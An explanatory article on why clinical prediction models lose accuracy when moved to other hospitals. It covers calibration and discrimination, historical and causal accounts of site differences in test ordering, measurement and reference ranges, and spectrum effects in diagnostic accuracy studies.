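# Why clinical prediction models lose accuracy at other hospitals: patient mix, test ordering, measurement and reference ranges

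## Clinical prediction models and what it means for one to work at another hospital

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded data to calculate the probability that the patient has a disease now or that some later event, such as death, will happen. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to test, treat or send home. QRISK2, for instance, gives a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and the Wells scores grade how likely a patient is to have a blood clot in a leg vein or the lung.

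A model that predicts well at the hospital where researchers built it often predicts worse at another. Some of the loss comes from overfitting, meaning that the formula has absorbed chance patterns in the original data that other groups of patients don't share. Some comes from differences in how the hospitals' data arise. For example, the formula treats creatinine as the same variable at both hospitals, but they may test different kinds of patients, order the test for different reasons, and use machines that give slightly different results.

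### A model with two laboratory values

Many published models are regression equations, and a small invented one is enough to show how they work. Suppose it predicts death in hospital among patients admitted with a severe infection, from two blood results: lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The first step is a weighted sum, the linear predictor:

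linear predictor = −4.0 + 0.5 × lactate (mmol/L) + 0.8 × creatinine (mg/dL)

The constant and the two weights come from past patients; they are the values that best fit the record of who died and who survived. A new patient has a lactate of 3.0 and a creatinine of 1.5, so the linear predictor is −4.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = −1.3. That number is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and a second step converts it to a probability:

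risk = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) = 0.21

Out of 100 patients with exactly these two results, then, the model predicts about 21 deaths.

The formula does not account for differences between hospitals. If another laboratory's creatinine method reads 0.2 mg/dL higher on the same blood, the linear predictor becomes −1.14 and the predicted risk 24%, though the patient is no sicker. If fewer patients with these same results die at the other hospital, because it admits them earlier or treats them better, the constant of −4.0 is wrong there.

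### Discrimination and calibration

"Working" covers two separate properties. One is discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who do not. The usual measure is the C-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For example, suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three who survived had 21%, 10% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor, and in five of them the patient who died had the higher risk. The C-statistic is the proportion of such pairs, 5/6 or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

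Halving all five risks leaves their order unchanged, so the C-statistic is still 0.83, although the model now predicts half as many deaths. Discrimination doesn't measure whether the predicted risks match how often patients die.

That second property is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. To see how a model departs from this, statisticians fit a second, very small regression to the patients they are testing it on, with the model's own linear predictor as the only input:

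log-odds of the outcome = a + b × linear predictor

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. The multiplier b is the calibration slope. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% die 75% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% die 25% of the time. The predictions are in the right direction but too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 2, the predictions are not extreme enough, so a predicted 25% corresponds to a true risk of 10%. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, note that slopes below 1 are often found when a model is tested on new data, which is what overfitting would produce.

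To find the calibration intercept, the statistician fixes b at 1 and estimates only a, which shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. An intercept of −0.69 means the true odds are half the predicted odds, so the patient above, with a predicted risk of 21%, would have a true risk of 12%.

How much a calibration error matters depends on how doctors use the predicted risk. If they only use it to rank patients for a ward round, only the order needs to be right. If they take a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk leads to many needless biopsies. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give this biopsy example in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* and observe that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model is used in a different place or period.

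### Testing a model somewhere else

External validation means running a model, unchanged, on patients from another site. A site is a hospital or laboratory in a given period, so the same hospital ten years later counts as another site. For the two-value model, the second hospital would supply the lactate, creatinine and outcome of, say, 1,000 past patients. Researchers would calculate each patient's risk with the original weights and add up the risks to get the expected number of deaths. If the model predicts 120 deaths and 80 patients died, the ratio of expected to observed deaths is 1.5, meaning the model predicts 50% more deaths than occurred. Researchers would also report the C-statistic and the calibration slope at the new site.

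Real results can be much worse than that. Researchers tested a model for death in hospital from COVID-19 on 24 cohorts covering 16 countries. Its pooled C-statistic was a respectable 0.77, but only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. Van Calster and colleagues give 95% prediction intervals, the ranges in which a further cohort's results would probably fall. The interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the C-statistic and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths. At another hospital, the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or about half as many.

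Models can also lose accuracy over time without being moved to another hospital. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and its calibration worsened over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died, against an average predicted risk of 5.6%. By 2011, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. The C-statistic, which measures discrimination, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so it did not reveal the worsening calibration.

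### Reproducibility and transportability

Much of the vocabulary for sorting such results comes from *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, which Amy Justice, Kenneth Covinsky and Jesse Berlin published in 1999. The paper defines reproducibility as accurate prediction in patients who come from the same population but whose data were not used to build the model, and transportability as accurate prediction in patients from a different but plausibly related population. Researchers can test reproducibility by holding back a random third of one hospital's records while building the model, then testing on those records. To test transportability, they can use patients in another city or in family doctors' practices.

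Distance alone doesn't make a second hospital a strong test of a model. If its patients, machines and routines are nearly identical to the first hospital's, it is in effect a second sample from the same population, and a good result there mostly confirms reproducibility. Justice, Covinsky and Berlin therefore asked how the new setting differs, and named five differences that commonly limit a model: historical period, geographic location, method, disease spectrum and length of follow-up. AHRQ's *Research Briefs*, a digest from the US government's health research agency, lists the same five. Disease spectrum and method are separate items, so a model may stay accurate when patients are more or less sick but lose accuracy when they are measured differently. The term "transportability" is now used more loosely. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) describe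 it as the ability to maintain performance across populations, and add that a risk equation often needs some updating where the disease is more or less common.

The Wells score for clots in the leg veins is a well-known example of a model that did not work well in a new setting. Among the Canadian hospital outpatients in whom it was developed, 3% of those with a low-risk score had a clot. In Dutch primary care the figure was 12%, too high for a doctor to rule out a clot from a low score (Moons, Altman and colleagues, 2009, *Prognosis and prognostic research*).

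Averages over many sites can hide differences between them. Riley and colleagues describe another model for leg-vein clots, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. Overall, expected and observed cases agreed almost perfectly, with a ratio of 1.02, but the prediction interval for the ratio in a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72. Whether a model works elsewhere therefore has to be answered separately for each new place, which is one reason Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever finally validated.

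The four differences between hospitals that matter most for laboratory data are patient mix, test ordering, measurement and reference ranges. Each makes the record depend on local practice as well as on the patient's illness.

- **Spectrum:** hospitals see patients who differ in severity and in the other conditions they have, and a test that separates the gravely ill from the healthy may do poorly among people in between.
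- **Test ordering:** doctors choose whom to test and when, so the mere existence of a lactate result at three in the morning is a sign that somebody was worried.
- **Measurement:** two instruments or chemical methods can return different numbers for the same tube of blood.
- **Reference ranges:** laboratories draw the line between normal and abnormal in different places, so a result recorded as "high", or as a multiple of the upper limit of normal, can stand for different concentrations.

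### Early history

This problem dates from the first computer models. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) describes a model for diagnosing congenital heart disease at a hospital laboratory in Salt Lake City. The model used a table of 33 diagnoses (one of them "normal") and 50 findings, with the frequency of each finding in each disease. It combined these frequencies, by Bayes' rule, with how common each disease was among the patients referred to the laboratory. In the paper's simplified example, two diseases have frequencies of 23% and 77%, and a patient's findings give the first disease a probability under 2%. If another clinic's referrals reversed the two frequencies, the same findings would give the first disease a probability of 16%.

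Warner and colleagues wrote that disease frequencies and patients' ages could vary with the population, but that the probabilities of each finding in each disease "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". In their first 36 cases, the computer's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists.

A larger test at the same hospital also went well, but it showed some problems. In *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Toronto, Veasy and Warner (1963) had three doctors make 202 examinations of 74 patients. The program listed the correct diagnosis 90% of the time and the doctors 88%. But normal hearts made up 32% of the new series, compared with 10% of referrals in the program's table. The program also gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73% when the findings came from an experienced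 paediatric cardiologist, but 50% when they came from a resident in internal medicine. The two doctors did not see exactly the same patients, but the formula and the hospital were the same. By 1968 the group had doubled its figure for the frequency of one common defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, from 8.1% to 16%. Veasy, Warner and Toronto (1968) warned in *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* that figures from their own laboratory "could be quite different for another laboratory".

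The model failed outside Salt Lake City. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of cardiovascular disorders*, Bruce and Yarnall (1966) used data from three sites and found that accuracy did not carry over from one to another. They attributed this to differences in the conditional probabilities, which Warner's group had expected to be the same everywhere.

The clearest early evidence came from psychiatry. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reviewed 58 diagnostic systems and identified two studies of mental disorders that together compared three kinds of test patient. Statistical formulas did best on the patients who had supplied the data, worse on new patients from the same population, and worse again on patients from a different one. Twenty years later, accuracy on new patients from the same population was named reproducibility, and accuracy on patients from a different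 population was named transportability. Decision trees, whose rules did not come from counts in any single population, did better than the statistical formulas on the new population.

Alvan Feinstein, a clinical epidemiologist, thought the whole enterprise was misconceived. In *The haze of Bayes, the aerial palaces of decision analysis* (Feinstein, 1977), he explained these models to clinicians for their "intellectual self-defense". He objected that the accuracy of clinical observations, the frequency of diseases and even the definitions of the findings changed from site to site, so a probability calculated at one site had no firm meaning at another.

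Tim de Dombal, a surgeon who had built successful diagnostic programs for abdominal pain, came to similar doubts from data. De Dombal, Staniland and Clamp (1981), in *Geographical Variation in Disease Presentation*, used international surveys of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with bleeding from the upper gut. The frequency of the diseases and the symptoms within each disease both varied greatly by place, which they saw as a considerable threat to any automated system. De Dombal doubted that data from one site could ever yield a program that worked at others. At each contributing site, probabilities pooled from all the sites did much better than those from a single other site, though not quite as well as the site's own.

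As a remedy, de Dombal and colleagues proposed large multinational case series, with every disease and symptom defined in advance. Much recent research instead uses records of routine care, often from three databases of intensive care stays. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from one Boston hospital, so testing a model within it can show reproducibility, or drift over the years, but little about performance at other hospitals. The eICU database pools stays from about 200 hospitals across the United States, which lets researchers compare hospitals. HiRID comes from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, so testing a model developed on MIMIC there changes the country, laboratory and clinical routine at once.

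## Causal theory: how a hospital's practices enter its patient records

Warner expected the probability of a finding in a given disease to be the same everywhere, and Bruce and Yarnall found that it was not. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, offer an explanation that also covers modern models. A model receives only data from a hospital, so anything that makes it fail there must appear as a difference between its training data and the data it now receives. They divide the sources of these differences into experimental sources, which the people who build and test a model can control, and inherent sources, which come from the way hospitals produce records.

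### Experimental sources

Overfitting and information leaks are experimental sources of lost accuracy. An information leak happens when the training data contain something that will be missing or meaningless when doctors use the model. Suppose researchers collect patients with a disease from one clinic and patients without it from another, then number one group after the other. The patient number will predict the disease in the training data but not in other patients.

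Mismatched definitions also make models less accurate. Two hospitals may report a test in different units, or count different patients as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sepsis model from the software company Epic did poorly in an outside test partly because the test used a more careful definition of sepsis.

People can also apply a model to a question it doesn't answer. A 1997 model estimated the risk of death for patients hospitalized with pneumonia, and its developers hoped to use it to choose which patients could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low predicted risk, but only because hospitals quickly put them in intensive care. At home they would have been in more danger than other patients.

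### From the disease to the record

Lasko and colleagues draw the inherent sources as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The core of the graph is a chain:

causes (C) → disease (Z) → effects (E)

In a heart attack, Z is the sudden death of heart muscle. Its causes include a clot in an artery and, less directly, diet, exercise and genes. Its effects include chest pain and the enzymes that dying muscle releases into the blood. The site, T, affects the causes because diets and genes differ from place to place, which makes heart attacks more common in some places than others.

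Staff usually cannot see C, Z or E directly. The record holds observations, O, such as laboratory results, images, billing codes and notes. These depend on the patient's true state, on the site's instruments, reagents, staff and financial incentives, and on selection variables, S, which represent decisions about what to observe and when. Doctors order many tests because they suspect an abnormal result, so the recorded results differ from those that untested patients would have had.

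A typical model estimates P(Y | O), the probability of an outcome Y given the observations. Comparing patients with the same observations does not remove the influence of the site. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented example. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. A computer flag for sepsis, calculated from lactate and other data, is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without.

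Out of 100 patients at A, the flag picks out 27 who have sepsis and 7 who don't. At B, it picks out 63 who have sepsis and 3 who don't. So 79% of flagged patients at A have sepsis, compared with 95% at B. The death rate among flagged patients is 68% at A and 77% at B, even though the disease, the flag's error rate and the care are the same at both hospitals.

If the model's input were the patient's true sepsis status, the gap would disappear. More generally, in Lasko and colleagues' graph, the disease and the outcome do not depend on the site among patients with the same true causes and effects. The site affects the outcome only through the causes, so once those are fixed, knowing the hospital gives no further information about it.

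The result needs two strong conditions. First, C has to include every cause that varies between places. Sadatsafavi and colleagues doubt that QRISK3, a later version of QRISK2, meets this condition. It has up to 22 predictors, but environment, lifestyle and access to preventive care also affect heart disease and may differ between populations. Second, the site must not affect the outcome in any other way. This condition fails if, for example, one hospital gives antibiotics sooner and so has fewer deaths than another hospital with equally sick patients.

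### One lactate result at two hospitals

Suppose a patient with an infection could go to either hospital A or hospital B. The hospitals may differ at eight points before the patient's lactate value reaches a model.

A hospital's patient records depend first on who arrives and how far their illness and treatment have progressed. In *Prehospital Lactate Measurement by Emergency Medical Services in Patients Meeting Sepsis Criteria*, ambulance crews measured lactate in 112 patients. Thirteen had 4 mmol/L or more, but only two of the 13 were still that high in the emergency department. Some of that fall is expected because these patients were selected for their high first readings, and the two measurements can't show how much of the rest was a real change in the patients. Whatever the cause, a model that uses the "first lactate" would often receive a different number at a hospital that records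 the ambulance reading than at one that records only the emergency department's.

The third is whether anyone orders the test, which depends on rules as well as judgment. In late 2015 the US agency that runs Medicare introduced SEP-1, which measures how hospitals manage sepsis. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covers 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals and reports an immediate rise in lactate testing. In the 26 hospitals with data for every quarter, the odds of a test rose by 62%. When a rule prompts the test, a lactate result is weaker evidence that a doctor was worried. Lactate results can also become less common. In *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis*, the share of sepsis admissions with no lactate result rose from 32.9% in 2018 to 50.4% in 2025. Doctors may have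 ordered fewer tests, or fewer results may have reached the database.

The fourth is how often staff repeat the test. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC database. After adjustment for severity and other factors, patients with planned admissions had their lactate measured 1.7 times as often as other patients, and women had theirs measured 6% less often than men.

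The fifth is the instrument. A bedside blood-gas machine often reports lactate along with oxygen and acidity, even if the doctor didn't want it, while the central laboratory may run it as a separate order. The two can also give different lactate values. The sixth is the reference range. If the upper limit of normal is 2.0 mmol/L at hospital A and 2.2 at hospital B, a result of 2.1 is high at A and normal at B.

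The seventh is the code under which the result is stored. Hospitals that use LOINC, a standard list of codes for laboratory tests, still sometimes choose different codes for equivalent tests. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, the important glucose variable was a serum test at one site and a test-strip reading, which has a different code, at another. Software that searches hospital B's records for hospital A's lactate code may find nothing.

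The last is how the software handles a missing result. Many developers fill in a normal value, assuming that doctors don't order tests they expect to be normal. In the two-value model described earlier, a patient with a lactate of 3.0 and a creatinine of 1.5 had a predicted risk of 21%. If nobody at B orders the lactate and the software fills in 1.0, the prediction falls to 9%. Other developers fill in a code such as −1. As Shahin and colleagues point out, the lactate column then also records whether anyone ordered the test.

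### Kinds of shift

Statisticians sort differences between hospitals by which part of the data changes. Let X be a model's inputs and Y the outcome. P(X) describes how common each input value is, and P(Y | X) is the risk among patients with given inputs. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, list four basic cases:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. One hospital has older patients, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk.
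- In label shift, the outcome frequency P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Sepsis is more common at one hospital but looks the same there.
- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not. A new treatment saves patients who would once have died with the same results.
- In anti-causal feature shift, P(X | Y) changes but P(Y) does not. A different machine gives different readings for the same disease.

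Label shift also changes the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose a lactate above 4 is three times as common in patients with sepsis as in others. A patient with that result has a 25% chance of sepsis at a hospital where 10% of patients have it, and a 56% chance at one where 30% do.

A difference in patient mix can produce either covariate or label shift, depending on what the model predicts. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, treats patient mix as the distribution of causes. If the model predicts a future event from its causes, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. If it detects a disease from its effects, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. The direction of prediction therefore determines whether calibration or discrimination suffers. If the hospital also acts directly on the effects, neither P(Y | X)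 nor P(X | Y) is stable. This often happens in diagnosis. For example, patients with sepsis may be sicker at one hospital and have higher lactates.

Differences in test ordering change both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients are identical. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) call this combination "clinical presence shift" in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*.

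When hospitals measure differently, the same illness produces different numbers, so P(X | Y) changes, which usually changes P(X) and P(Y | X) too. Differences in reference ranges have the same effect when the input is a "high" flag or a multiple of the upper limit of normal. If hospitals use that limit to define the outcome, the meaning of Y also changes.

Different causes can produce the same statistical differences between two hospitals' data, so comparing the data may not reveal which cause is responsible. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model whose inputs look different at a second hospital. Investigators try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. It barely helps because the hospitals have different monitoring equipment, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. *Cross-Site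 Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* reports a similar result with real data. The inputs differed between hospitals, but reweighting gave almost no improvement, which suggests that more than the inputs had changed. Butler and colleagues think such mixtures of changes are the usual case in health care.

### Separating the hospital from the disease

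One response is to drop every input that varies between hospitals. Lasko and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy too much, because nearly everything in a record varies. Information about the care process is also useful. For example, a radiologist wants to know why a colleague ordered a scan. Jeanselme and colleagues found some evidence in MIMIC that such information helps. Among models trained on weekday admissions and tested on weekend ones, the model that included the timing and choice of tests did better than those that ignored them. However, the change from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is mild compared with a move to another hospital.

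Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model in two. Each hospital trains its own process model, P(C, E | O, T, S), which estimates the hidden causes and effects from that hospital's observations. All hospitals share a disease model, P(Z, Y | C, E), which predicts the disease and outcome from those estimates.

De Fauw and colleagues developed a program that used eye scans to recommend whether patients needed a specialist. Its error rate rose from 5.5% to 46% on a different type of scanner. One part of the program turned the raw scan into a map of tissue layers, and the other made the recommendation from the map. Retraining only the first part on the new scanner's images cut the error rate there to 3%.

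This worked because the hidden variables were known, and people could mark the tissue layers on training scans. But a patient record doesn't show what an untested patient's lactate was, or how well the tissues were supplied with oxygen. A process model for lactate would have to learn how the hospital's machines measure it, whom its doctors test and when, what treatment came before the sample, and which local codes correspond to which tests. It would need retraining whenever any of these changed.

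Researchers can infer the hidden variables without labels by finding patterns in the data. Lasko and Mesa extracted 2,000 statistically independent patterns from a large set of records and used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The top predictors matched the leading causes of the main type of liver cancer, in the correct order, so the patterns seem to correspond to real diseases. However, the study did not test a shared disease model at a second hospital, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no implementation of the full scheme.

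They also agree that a hospital that must retrain half of the model can do well by retraining all of it. They argue for the split because the shared half would contain medical knowledge that hospitals could exchange, and the local half would show how each hospital delivers care.

### Whether records can reveal the hidden causes

That case depends on being able to tell the two halves apart. In the sepsis example, flagged patients died more often at B because the flag was imperfect and B had more sepsis. Shahin and colleagues show that a different explanation fits the same records exactly:

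| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, A and B | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis, A and B | 80% and 80% | 68% and 77% |
| Deaths among other patients, A and B | 20% and 20% | 23% and 32% |

Both explanations predict the same numbers of deaths and survivors among flagged and unflagged patients at each hospital. Moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would not change the patient's risk of death if the first explanation is true, but would raise it by 9.6 percentage points if the second is. More records of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely without showing which explanation is true. Equal death rates among flagged patients would not show whether the move affects risk either, because differences in care and in patients can cancel out, though an exact cancellation would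 be a coincidence.

If doctors decide whom to test based on suspicions that track the lactate level, the records do not determine the levels of untested patients. Shahin and colleagues constructed two sets of levels for these patients, both consistent with everything in the records. In one, lactate and the decision to test for it together carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome, and in the other 0.556.

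Further measurement can resolve the ambiguity. If every patient at both hospitals had a test that showed sepsis status without error, researchers could calculate the flag's error rate and the death rates. Two imperfect tests would also be enough if every patient had both, their errors were independent, sepsis were either present or absent, and it were more common at one hospital than the other. Each test would have to have the same error rates at both hospitals, which differences between instruments would prevent. Creatinine comes closer than lactate to being measured in everyone because nearly every inpatient has a routine panel that includes it.

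A hospital can still predict its own patients' deaths accurately without knowing why death rates differ elsewhere. But if a shared model predicts well at several hospitals, that doesn't show that it models only disease. The quality of the process model also matters. If the flag had been wrong for 2% of patients, with the same proportions flagged, a difference in patients could have explained a gap of at most 2.9 points.

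### How much each source contributes

The causal graph shows where a hospital's practices can affect the data, but not by how much. Lasko and colleagues argue that inherent sources probably cause many failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured how much either group of sources contributes.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) partly explains the loss of accuracy in one model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital. When its developers applied it across hospitals, a change in the inputs appeared to lower accuracy by 15.4% in a subgroup with 41.8% of the new patients. The most important input was the number of emergency department visits. After they corrected how they extracted that number from the records, the change in inputs no longer produced a significant drop. The apparent difference between patients was at least partly a data-processing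 error, which is an experimental source of change. The paper's method separates changes in the inputs from changes in their relation to the outcome. A different machine or testing habit can cause both, so the method cannot show how much of a loss of accuracy comes from patient mix, test ordering, measurement or reference ranges.

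## Spectrum bias and case mix: theory and studies of diagnostic accuracy

Much of what researchers know about patient mix comes from studies of single tests rather than whole models. These studies usually report sensitivity, the proportion of patients with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the proportion of patients without it who test negative. Neither calculation uses the ratio of patients with the disease to patients without it, so doctors often assume that a test has the same sensitivity and specificity at any hospital. Warner's group made the same assumption in 1961 about the frequency of each finding in each disease.

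### Why accuracy depends on the kinds of patients

Patients with the same disease differ from one another, and a test may detect some of them more easily than others. Suppose it catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. At a hospital where 80% of cases are severe, the sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. At a clinic where 20% are severe, it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The test performs identically in severe cases at both places, and in mild cases too. In general:

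sensitivity = sum over kinds of patient of (share of patients with the disease × detection rate in that kind)

Specificity is the same sort of average over patients without the disease, so it depends on what other conditions they have. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give an example from patients who came to emergency departments short of breath. Doctors measure BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, to check whether heart failure is the cause. Among 842 patients without acute heart failure, a cut-off of 100 pg/mL gave a specificity of 76%. But 72 of them had a chronically weak heart and were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP averaged 346 pg/mL, compared with 110 in the rest. Without those 72 patients, the specificity would have been about 82%.

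Severity usually varies along a scale rather than falling into two groups. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a population in which each person has a true value, such as fasting glucose, and has the disease if that value is above a threshold. The test measures the value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. They then shifted the whole population up the scale. As the disease became more common, a larger share of those with it were far above the threshold, so sensitivity rose. A larger share of those without it were just below the threshold, so specificity fell. Each changed by about 30 percentage points over the simulated range.

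However, sensitivity and specificity did not depend only on prevalence (the proportion of people who have the disease). In a second simulation, the population had two well-separated groups, with few people near the threshold. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation.

Characteristics other than severity can also affect a test's accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Its positive likelihood ratio, the number by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease, was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140 mm Hg and 3.8 in those with higher pressures. A positive result would raise a 20% chance of disease to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

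### From Ransohoff and Feinstein to the urine dipstick

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) introduced the idea to medicine in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They asked why so many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. They found that some of the original studies had included too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease. In others, the people who interpreted the test had not worked independently of those who made the diagnosis. One of the paper's examples was CEA, a blood protein that researchers had hoped would reveal colorectal cancer. Staff at another laboratory who tried the original method detected only 65% of these cancers.

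Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, tested the idea on the urine dipstick, a paper strip that changes colour at signs of a urinary infection. They studied 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the dipstick test and urine culture, the doctor recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Technicians who did not know these estimates then did both tests on everyone.

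The dipstick detected 92% of the infections found by culture in the 107 patients whom doctors thought more likely than not to be infected, and 56% in the other 259. Part of this gap may come from the culture, since bacteria can grow from a contaminated sample or from a patient whom they are not making ill. Such cases probably make up a larger share of positive cultures when symptoms are few, so some of the dipstick's apparent misses may have been correct negatives. Still, a hospital that tests everybody at admission would find many more "missed" infections than one that tests only patients with typical symptoms.

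Published examples of varying sensitivity are less common than examples of varying specificity, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a paper on diagnosing a stomach infection from tissue samples.

### Comparing the very sick with the very well

A case-control study can easily end up with a misleading spectrum by recruiting patients with the disease in one place and healthy people in another, because this leaves out the doubtful patients for whom doctors need the test. In a random population sample from *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, a study of COVID-19 antibody tests, 241 of 856 samples (28%) had intermediate values on the reference test. A study that recruited only clear-cut cases and controls would have left them out.

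Researchers measure the inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Diagnostic odds ratios in studies with a separate control group were 3.0 times as high as those in studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A threefold increase would raise the ratio from 16 to 48, the ratio for a test with sensitivity and specificity of about 87%.

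Later evidence is consistent with this but less precise. Among 487 other accuracy studies, the ratio was 4.9 for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The inflation also appears in external validations of clinical prediction rules, which are simple prediction models. Across 287 validation studies, those with a case-control design had diagnostic odds ratios 2.2 times as high as the rest (1.2 to 4.3). An external validation can therefore still overstate a model's accuracy.

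Usher-Smith and colleagues use an invented example to show what this could mean for a family doctor. A test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study of 40 hospital patients with infections and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic. If 10% of the doctor's patients with sore throats and coughs have a bacterial infection, a positive result seems to mean a 78% chance that the patient has one. In a study of the general population, the same test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50% at the same 10% prevalence.

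Case-control studies also distort predictive values, the probabilities of disease after a positive or negative result. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of three classic signs of an abscess near the spinal cord, which matched 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who had back pain but no abscess. Five patients with an abscess and one without had all three signs, so the study reported a predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. But the researchers had set the prevalence at one in three by choosing two controls for each case. If 1% of emergency patients with back pain had an abscess, the predictive value would be about 9%.

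### Bias or effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein's paper led others to speak of "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because accuracy does vary between groups of patients. On this view, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. In a pooled analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, for example, the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of accuracy, was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without, and both sets of studies could be right. Other researchers keep the word "bias" for cases where a test performs differently from what its users have reason to expect. This would include a surgeon who relied on the estimate from patients with symptoms when screening patients without them.

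The distinction between spectrum bias and spectrum effects is useful for prediction models. A better study could remove the flaw in a case-control validation, but no improvement in design can guarantee that the accuracy measured at one hospital will hold at the next. Some researchers have gone further and called test accuracy unpredictable because it depends on too many factors. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* addresses this confusion, using the Pap smear for cervical cancer as its example.

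### How discrimination can fall while every probability stays right

The same reasoning applies to prediction models, which combine many findings. At a hospital that admits everyone from the mildly ill to the dying, the two-value model for patients with severe infections predicts a wide range of risks, and ranking the patients is easy. On a ward that takes only patients with lactates between 2 and 4, the patients are more alike, so ranking them is hard even if every predicted risk is correct.

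A standard simplification shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the linear predictor has a normal distribution with mean m₁ in patients who have the outcome and m₀ in those who do not, and the same standard deviation s in both groups. By Bayes' rule, each extra unit of the linear predictor then raises the log-odds of the outcome by

(m₁ − m₀) / s²

This is the calibration slope, which is 1 in a perfectly calibrated model, so m₁ − m₀ must equal s². Now pick one patient with the outcome and one without. The difference between their linear predictors has mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The C-statistic is the probability that this difference is above zero:

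C = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The C-statistic is 0.76 if s = 1 and 0.64 if s = 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and the only difference is that the patients in the second group are more alike.

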